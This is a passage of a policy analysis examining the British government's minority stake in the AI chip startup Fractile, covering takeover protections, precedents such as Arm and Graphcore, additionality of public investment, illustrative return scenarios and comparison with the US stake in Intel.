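The government's shares would give it very little power to stop a takeover. If a bidder offers to buy the whole company and acquires 90% of the shares covered by the offer, British law lets the bidder force the remaining shareholders to sell, and the two public funds' stake is too small to prevent this. Startup investors also commonly agree to "drag-along" rights, which let a smaller majority make everyone else join a sale.

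A special share, or golden share, would be much stronger. The company's constitution gives the share's owner a veto over certain decisions, even though the share may be worth only £1. The British government has held golden shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce since the 1980s, where they protect limits on foreign shareholdings. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the United States obtained a golden share that lets it veto moving the company's headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Fractile's shareholders would have to agree to a golden share, and they would probably expect something in return because it would make the company harder to sell and so worth less to them.

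The government could also have attached conditions to its investment, such as requiring Fractile to keep its headquarters and a certain number of engineers in Britain, or to pay money back if it left. Such conditions are easier to obtain before an investment than after it, but the public funds had little bargaining power in such a popular round.

Nothing published suggests the government obtained a golden share or any such condition. Travers Smith notes that the Sovereign AI fund does not require its companies to stay in Britain and relies on "incentives, not mandates". The fund has a right of first refusal in some companies, but this only lets it buy more shares. When a member of the House of Lords asked in June how ministers would keep growing companies in the country, the reply described public computing, government purchasing and sites for data centres. The terms of the Fractile deal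 are secret, so it may include an unannounced condition, but that would depart from the fund's usual practice.

Darling's organisation, The New Contract, used freedom of information requests to examine the fund before the Fractile deal. It found that the government had attached no conditions to its investments and that more than a third of the companies it had backed were American-owned. Darling concludes that the state is "helpless" to prevent these companies from relocating or selling themselves to a large technology company.

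Ministers have powers over a sale of Fractile that don't depend on owning shares. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who wants to acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields must first get the government's approval. Those fields include computer processors, so a takeover of Fractile would almost certainly need approval. Ministers can also examine smaller purchases that bring influence over a company, and sales of assets such as patents. They can block a deal, set conditions or order the buyer to sell.

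In 2022 the government used the National Security and Investment Act to make Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, sell at least 86% of Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport. Vishay, an American company, eventually bought the factory. The Act lets ministers intervene only to protect national security, and most of the deals they have blocked involved buyers with links to China or Russia. An American company that wanted to buy Fractile would have a much better chance of approval, perhaps with conditions. The Act also doesn't stop a company from gradually doing more of its hiring in California.

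The Series C probably did not require approval. The new shares made up about a tenth of the company, so no investor is likely to have crossed the 25% threshold in this round. The Cabinet Office's announcement does not mention a review.

### What happened to Arm and Graphcore?

SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for about £24 billion and made legally binding promises to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and to double the number of British staff within five years. It could do this because British takeover rules allow a bidder for a listed company to make binding commitments about what it will do after the purchase. The rules generally don't cover a private company such as Fractile, so ministers would need a separate contract or conditions under the 2021 Act to hold a buyer to similar promises.

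In 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for up to $40 billion. Regulators in several countries objected, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. Arm then announced plans to cut up to 15% of its workforce, mainly in Britain and the United States, a few months after the five-year promise on jobs ended. The following year it listed its shares in New York, although British ministers had lobbied for London.

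Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge despite being foreign-owned, and the hardware plan describes it as Britain's most valuable company. The country has kept much of the skilled work but has little say over who owns Arm or where its shares trade.

Graphcore, a Bristol designer of AI chips, is a closer match for Fractile. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020. Its hardware worked, but it struggled to win customers from Nvidia. SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million investors had put in. Graphcore stayed in Bristol and began hiring again. In 2025 it also announced plans to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years and create 500 jobs there.

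A ban on foreign takeovers would probably not have saved Graphcore as an independent company. It needed money and customers, and a ban would have removed a buyer willing to provide the money. Graphcore had asked ministers to use its chips in public supercomputers, but Isambard-AI in Bristol runs on Nvidia's. The state's purchase of Fractile's hardware addresses the same needs more directly than a golden share would.

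If Fractile succeeds, the risk is instead that its investors might sell it to a foreign company, though ministers would want it to stay British. EMEA Finance gives the example of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Under American ownership, DeepMind has stayed in London and become one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

### Does a British chip bring leverage?

Kendall argues that Britain can gain influence without making everything itself, by becoming a "keystone" in the world's technology that other countries can't do without. Narayan made the same argument in the Cabinet Office press release announcing the OLIX investment: "Countries that build chips will build leverage." The Sovereign AI fund's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), calls this a "sovereign edge", as opposed to a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry.

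The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has refused to let it sell them to China. Other countries have to take Dutch policy into account because they can't buy these machines from anyone else. But American pressure helped bring about the restrictions, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so even a monopoly does not give a small country complete freedom.

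Fractile is nowhere near that position. Its customers could buy from Nvidia, Cerebras or d-Matrix, or design their own chips. Even if Britain won the 5% of the AI chip market that ministers hope for, other suppliers could replace it fairly quickly. Britain would also find it hard to stop deliveries from a Taiwanese factory to an American data centre, because the chips would never enter the UK. It might be able to restrict exports of the designs, but that threat could drive customers to other suppliers and damage the company the government wanted to support.

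Arm is a better example for the government's case. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful processor designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. Arm had a Japanese owner at the time, but British law still applied because its engineers and headquarters were in Britain. This suggests that keeping Fractile's design work in the country would give ministers more influence than keeping a small stake in the company.

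Fractile could also make Britain less dependent without giving it power over anyone else. According to Kendall, five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2026, up from about 60% a year earlier. Another competitive supplier would give British buyers an alternative if Nvidia raised its prices or put other customers first. Buyers in every country would get much the same benefit, but the profits and skilled jobs could still be worth having in Britain.

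### The "vassal state" warning

Two weeks before the Fractile announcement, the trade body UKAI warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" dependent on foreign powers for essential technology. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported that UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, wanted substantial funding and a single national strategy. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Sovereign AI fund and the hardware plan but complained that "nothing joins them together".

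UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud failure that affected banks, businesses and courts. A British chip would not have prevented it, because those organisations depended on Google's service whatever hardware it ran on. They would need a second provider, or the ability to run their most important systems themselves, to be better protected. The example supports UKAI's complaint that investments in individual companies do not amount to a plan.

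Charlotte Wilson of the cybersecurity company Check Point made a similar criticism, calling piecemeal funding announcements "tactical at best" (Woollacott, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, 2026). *Navigating AI sovereignty* (Bennett School, 2025), a Cambridge policy brief, argued that public money can deepen dependence if the state pays for research but public services keep buying from established foreign companies. British startups then don't get the early customers they need, and overseas businesses end up using the results.

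The government has answered part of this criticism with the December contracts, which give three British companies the early customer that the Bennett School said was missing. But ministers have not coordinated their plans for chips, models and cloud services. A minister told the Lords that suppliers of public cloud services must offer good value and security, and that the government does not choose or exclude them purely by nationality. This helps public bodies get good service at a reasonable price, but it also makes them likely to keep buying from the same American companies.

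UKAI and the government agree on more than the phrase "vassal state" suggests. Flagg had earlier argued that sovereignty should mean control and resilience, and that Britain should not try to be self-sufficient, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Plans Fall Short Without Backing Home Firms, Warns UKAI*. That is close to Kendall's definition. They disagree mainly about how much to spend and how strongly to favour British suppliers. UKAI's members would benefit from higher spending and a stronger preference for British suppliers.

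*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on an open letter that technology executives sent to the government in September, asking for 40 times the Sovereign AI fund's original budget. That money could pay for a great deal of computing capacity in Britain and many more purchases from companies like Fractile. Those companies would still depend on foreign factories, since £20 billion is only about half of what TSMC alone planned to spend on plants and equipment in 2026.

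## Is the stake a good use of public money?

Public money does the most good when it leads a company to do something it would not otherwise have done, an effect officials call additionality. The public investment in Fractile probably made little difference to the funding round, which private investors were eager to join. The stake could still make a profit or influence what the company does later.

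### Would the round have closed anyway?

Fractile would almost certainly have raised the money it wanted without the two public funds. Four large venture firms led the round, and at least 21 other private investors joined them. In August Fractile expected to raise about $600 million, and in November it announced $720 million, which is about $120 million (£90 million) more. Unless the public funds put in more than that difference, private investors alone supplied everything Fractile had wanted in August.

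The Subsidy Advice Unit (2026), part of the UK's competition regulator, explained in a report on the British Business Bank that a subsidy must not pay for something the recipient would have done anyway, in a similar way and at a similar time. This legal test for additionality probably doesn't apply to the Fractile deal, because a share purchase at the market price isn't a subsidy. But under a similar principle of its own, the bank is supposed to take extra risk where this draws private money into "underserved parts of the market", and AI chip startups were hardly underserved in autumn 2026.

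Investing on the same terms as private investors protects taxpayers from overpaying. It also makes it harder to show that the state's money was needed (additionality), because a company needs the state less when more private investors are willing to pay that price. The Subsidy Advice Unit asked the business department to explain in more detail how the bank tests for additionality in each programme, and to consider which private investors the bank might crowd out.

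If investors wanted to buy more shares than Fractile was selling in the round, the public funds bought shares that other investors would have bought, and Fractile raised the same amount as it would have without public money.

Fractile and its lead investors could say whether they turned any investors away, and whether any private investor joined only because the state did. The order of payment would also help show whether public money was needed. Fractile started issuing the shares in September. If most of the private money arrived before the public funds committed, the round did not depend on them.

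### What could the state still add?

The state's involvement could reassure other investors. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese government funds backed AI companies that looked weaker than those chosen by private funds, but that these companies then grew faster. Private funds often followed the government's lead. Of the AI companies with both kinds of funding, 71% received government money first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI.

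Fractile had attracted well-known private investors before the British funds bought in, so the signal of government backing was less useful to it. That signal might matter more to cautious customers, such as public bodies in allied countries. The best evidence of this would be orders from buyers who said the British government's involvement had influenced them.

The state might also persuade Fractile to keep more of its work in Britain. But nine months before the deal, the company had already promised to expand in London and Bristol, and the government has not announced any new condition. To show that the investment affected where Fractile works, ministers would need to point to a contract term, or to a plan that the company changed after the government became involved.

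A third argument is that Britain lacks investors who can fund large companies. The BVCA, the trade body for British venture firms, told Parliament in its *Written evidence from British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association* that growing companies often turn to American investors from the Series B stage onwards. It cited the bank's finding that American companies receive 1.4 times as much late-stage funding as British ones. The BVCA's members would benefit from more public money, but the gap is real. Fractile, however, had no trouble raising money, because American firms were willing to invest. Public money could do little to change the amount Fractile raised, but it could keep slightly more of the company's ownership in Britain.

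The state also gets a share of any profit, even if private investors would have funded Fractile without it. But profit alone is a weak reason for a government to buy shares, since private investors can invest for profit without its help.

### What might a £50 million stake be worth?

The government has not published what the two funds paid, so the figures below are only an illustration. They assume the funds invested a combined £50 million at a valuation of £5.2 billion.

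The stake would start at 0.96% of the company. Fractile will probably issue more shares to raise money and reward staff, and these are assumed to reduce every existing holding by 30%:

stake after later share issues = £50 million ÷ £5.2 billion × 70% = 0.67%

If Fractile were then worth £20 billion, the stake would be worth about £134 million, or 2.7 times what the funds paid. Over seven years, that would be a return of about 15% a year.

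The return from a £1 billion sale is harder to work out because it depends on the type of shares. If the price were split equally among all shares, the public stake would bring in £6.7 million. But venture investors often have a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Suppose the Series B investors, who paid £163 million, and the Series C investors, who paid £539 million, all have this right. Suppose also that later investors pay £500 million for 30% of the company on the same terms. That would value Fractile at about £1.7 billion, which is plausible for a company heading for a disappointing sale. The three groups would be owed £1.2 billion in total, so a £1 billion sale would repay them about 83p in the pound. The public funds would get back £42 million, and founders and staff with ordinary shares would get nothing. If the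 later investors had the right to be paid before the others, the public funds would get about £36 million.

| Outcome | Value of the stake | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fractile is worth £20 billion | £134 million | £84 million profit |
| Sale for £1 billion, with an equal-ranking preference | £42 million | £8 million loss |
| Sale for £1 billion, without a preference | £7 million | £43 million loss |
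| Fractile fails and its assets are worth nothing to shareholders | £0 | £50 million loss |

A preference would therefore make a big difference to the taxpayer if Fractile were sold for a low price, but it would not help if the company failed and left nothing to share out. Sovereign AI says it matches private investors' terms, so its shares should carry the same preference as theirs, but the government has not confirmed this.

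The government usually borrows to invest, and the table leaves out the interest. At an assumed 4.5% a year, £50 million of borrowing would cost £68 million to repay after seven years. Fractile would have to be worth about £10.1 billion by then, almost twice its November valuation, for the taxpayer to break even.

If Fractile could only end up worth £20 billion or nothing, it would need a 37% chance of success for the funds to expect their £50 million back, and a 51% chance to cover the interest too. That is a lot to expect of a company without a finished product. Private investors may well expect a small chance of a much larger success. If success meant a £50 billion company, a 20% chance would be enough to cover the interest as well.

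Much of the difficulty comes from the November share price. At the May price, a 7% chance of Fractile reaching £20 billion would have been enough for the funds to expect their money back.

### Why shares can look cheaper than grants

If a government borrows £50 million to give a company a grant, public debt rises by £50 million. Borrowing the same sum to buy shares may not have that effect, depending on how the government measures debt. The measure the UK government adopted in autumn 2024 subtracts the value of the shares from the borrowing, so buying them does not immediately make its debt target harder to meet. If the shares later lose their value, measured debt rises then.

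The National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog, notes in *Managing the government's financial investments* (2026) that this change gives the government more reason to use loans and shares. The government plans to spend £23.8 billion on them in the five years to March 2030. To discourage poor investments, the Treasury introduced rules on approving deals, managing risk and reporting results.

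Those rules were only partly in place in March 2026. The National Audit Office was able to assess six of the nine main controls and found five in operation, two of which needed improvement. It also found that public investors lacked clear guidance on how much profit they should give up to achieve a policy aim. Ministers have described the Fractile investment as both a commercial opportunity and a way to strengthen Britain. Unless they state how they balance these two aims, they can defend a poor result on one by pointing to the other.

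The Treasury also wants specialist public institutions to manage most of these investments. By March it had named five, all of them older than the rules, which came out in October 2024. Sovereign AI was not one of the five because it opened 18 months after the rules came out.

### Do government venture funds work?

The research is moderately encouraging about mixed public and private investment, but less so about deals like Fractile's.

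In the 2010 version of *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital*, Brander, Du and Hellmann compared 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture funding between 2000 and 2008. They counted a company as successful if it listed on a stock market or another company bought it, unless they knew the price was less than investors had put in. About 19% of the companies with some government-backed money succeeded, compared with 15% of those with only private money.

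Brander and colleagues found that companies did best when government-backed funds supplied a minority of the money. When those funds supplied most but not all of it, companies did worse than those with only private money, particularly if they first raised money when private funding was plentiful. The researchers still found this pattern after allowing for the possibility that government funds had picked better companies, but they cautioned that their method had limits.

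The Fractile deal fits this pattern in one respect, because the state supplied a small part of a mostly private round. But the benefit appeared only when governments supported privately run funds, for example by investing in them. Small investments by government-owned funds had no significant effect, and both of Fractile's public investors are government-owned. Of the companies with government-backed money, 81% had received some of it in their first venture round, so the study is much better evidence about helping young companies than about joining a late round. It also excluded companies that had received more than $1 billion of investment, a limit Fractile has almost reached.

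*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies with both government and private venture capital raised more in total than those with private funding alone, and that the extra money explained most of their greater success. Government funds mostly added to private investment rather than replacing it. If Fractile would have raised the same amount without the state, the stake did not bring the main benefit the study found.

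Earlier work on Canada was less favourable. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) found signs that government-backed funds there had crowded out private investors and done less than private funds to help companies succeed.

Funds that governments run themselves have a weaker record. *The Performance of Publicly Managed Venture Capital Funds* (Dubovik and Steegmans, 2017) compared 22,494 companies in 83 countries by who invested in their first round. When a publicly managed fund invested alongside private ones, the chance of a successful listing or sale was 5.1 percentage points lower than with private money alone. That is a large difference, since the average across all the companies was 21%.

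However, only 378 companies had this mixture, and most of the effect came from the United States. In Europe it was close to zero. Dubovik and Steegmans suggest this may be partly because governments have social aims as well as financial ones.

All these studies also count a sale to a foreign company as a success if the price is high enough. Investors would agree, but ministers who bought shares in Fractile to keep its technology in Britain might not.

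### The British Business Bank's own results

The bank has done reasonably well on the measures it uses. According to the National Audit Office's *British Business Bank* (2020), it met or beat its target for financial returns in each of its first five years and earned 3.6% in 2018–19. It also attracted £5.60 of private money for every £1 it invested, about twice what the government had expected. The auditors pointed out that the economy had been fairly healthy during those years. Most of the bank's share investments were also too recent to evaluate.

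The ratio of private to public money is a poor measure of additionality. A £50 million public stake in Fractile's £539 million round would mean £9.80 of private money for every £1 from the state, far above the bank's average. But the ratio is high because private investors were keen to invest, and for the same reason the public money made little difference.

The British Business Bank commissioned a better test of British Patient Capital, its main venture investment arm. The *Interim Evaluation of British Patient Capital* (2023) surveyed 48 companies and compared the arm's investments with similar companies that had other venture backing. It found the finance "partially additional", in that it mostly helped companies raise money sooner and, to a lesser extent, raise more of it. A quarter of the companies surveyed said they would not have achieved their growth at all without the finance.

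The consultants estimated that each £1 of cost would produce £3.20 of additional economic output. This estimate relies partly on forecasts to 2031, and companies may exaggerate how much an investor has helped them. Unlike the Fractile investment, these investments went through private funds, and the average deal was about £5 million, less than a hundredth of Fractile's round.

The bank's programme for investing directly in research-heavy companies is a closer match. By August 2023, the programme had invested or committed £111.4 million across 16 companies, an average of £7 million each, alongside £724 million from other investors. The British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital Response to the Future Fund* reports the evaluators' view that the programme could do more by leading funding rounds, but private firms led Fractile's round.

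The bank's overall investment record is somewhat reassuring. IT Brief UK reports that the bank made £115 million of realised gains in 2025–26, and puts the bank's lifetime return at 2.2 times the money invested. But the bank invested most of that money in other companies at much lower prices, so its record is only a rough guide to how a stake in Fractile will do.

### Can the state be a fair customer?

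The government is now Fractile's customer as well as its shareholder. It may favour the company unduly, because buying Fractile's chips could raise the value of the government's shares and rejecting them could lower it.

The first of these is weak if the stake is small. Suppose Fractile's share of the December contracts is £49 million, and investors raise the company's value by £490 million as a result. A public stake of 0.96% would gain less than £5 million on paper, so buying £49 million of unsuitable hardware for that gain would make no financial sense.

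Rejecting a poor product would have a larger effect. If Fractile failed the government's tests and its value halved, a £50 million stake would lose £25 million on paper. That is still less than the cost of the hardware, so a government that cared only about money would reject the product. But ministers have publicly praised the company, and officials may not want to embarrass them. This could influence small decisions, such as whether to allow Fractile another six months or make a test slightly easier.

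Other suppliers could suffer too. The state owns shares in Fractile and OLIX but is not known to own any in Lumai, the third company with a December contract. All three may compete, possibly against foreign companies, for the £250 million of specialised hardware that the government plans to buy later. A losing bidder could reasonably ask whether the government's shareholdings influenced the choice.

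The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has been open about the two roles, and mentioned the investments in Fractile and OLIX when it announced the contracts. But the government does not appear to have published any rules for keeping the two roles apart.

Under Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), Ashman, the managing partner, takes no part in decisions that might affect her own interests. She agreed the arrangements with the department's most senior civil servant. The fund's chair, James Wise, could face similar conflicts because, as TechRound reported at the launch, he was to remain a partner at Balderton. The declaration covers only Ashman's private interests and does not address Wise's interests or the state's position as both owner and buyer.

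The most useful protection would be an independent test of the hardware, with a published pass mark and published results. Officials who had no part in the share purchase could then decide whether to accept the chips. This would also help Fractile, since other customers would take a pass more seriously if they knew the government had been willing to fail the chips.

### How does the deal compare with the American stake in Intel?

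In August 2025 the United States government took about 10% of Intel, one of the few companies that both designs and manufactures advanced chips. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents showing how the government got the shares. It received them in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. A government lawyer told Intel not to mistake the talks for a negotiation, and the board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive. The directors approved the deal two days later.

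One Intel shareholder is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won improvements, including immediate payment of the grants. The court has scheduled a hearing for 10 December 2026.

The US government's investment in Intel has made money so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and $24 billion in early November, a fall of 60% in less than five months. The November value is still 2.7 times the $8.9 billion in grants, the same multiple as in the £20 billion example for Fractile.

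| | United States and Intel | Britain and Fractile |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | About 10% | Not published, probably below 3.4% |
| What the state gave | $8.9 billion of grants already awarded | New money, amount not published |
| How the price was set | Government pressure on the company | Negotiation led by private investors |
| Current value | Visible daily on the stock market | An estimate between funding rounds |

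The American deal with Intel provided even less new money, because the company was already due to receive the funds. The deal's large paper profit therefore doesn't show whether public money achieved anything that wouldn't have happened without it, and a profit on Fractile wouldn't either.

Britain's approach was fairer to the company and its other shareholders. Fractile could choose its investors, and the state seems to have paid the same price as everyone else. The Intel deal is more open, since any American can look up the number of shares and work out what they are worth.

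It also shows how a government can combine a shareholding with its other powers. According to Stan, the government's lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. There is no sign that British officials put similar pressure on Fractile or its customers. Still, a government with a large stake in one supplier may be tempted to use its other powers to help that supplier.

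### The best case for the investment, and the best case against

The investment is easiest to defend as a small part of a large portfolio. Venture investors expect many companies to fail and rely on a few big successes to cover the losses. A public fund that avoided expensive companies might miss those successes. Experienced private investors put far more of their clients' money into Fractile at the same time, which limits the risk that the state badly overpaid. If Fractile becomes one of the world's main suppliers of AI chips, British taxpayers will share in profits that would otherwise have gone mainly to American funds.

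The bank can also afford the possible loss. A £50 million stake would be less than 1% of its £5.8 billion investment portfolio. In return, the state gets a closer view of an important technology and can keep investing if private investors stop. Being able to keep investing could be the most valuable part of the deal, because chip companies need money for years and Fractile might have to raise it when investors have lost interest in AI. Public money would then have a much better chance of making a difference than it did in November.

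The strongest argument against the stake is that the government paid a high price to invest in a company that did not need its investment. The £50 million could have funded five £10 million investments in younger companies, where the research suggests that public money is more likely to help. Or it could have increased the December contracts by a third, giving British researchers more hardware and the suppliers a larger installation to show other customers.

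The case against the stake is stronger on what is known so far. Fractile would have to roughly double in value just to cover the cost of borrowing, before the government made any profit. The argument for a wider public benefit depends on conditions or future support that the government has not announced.
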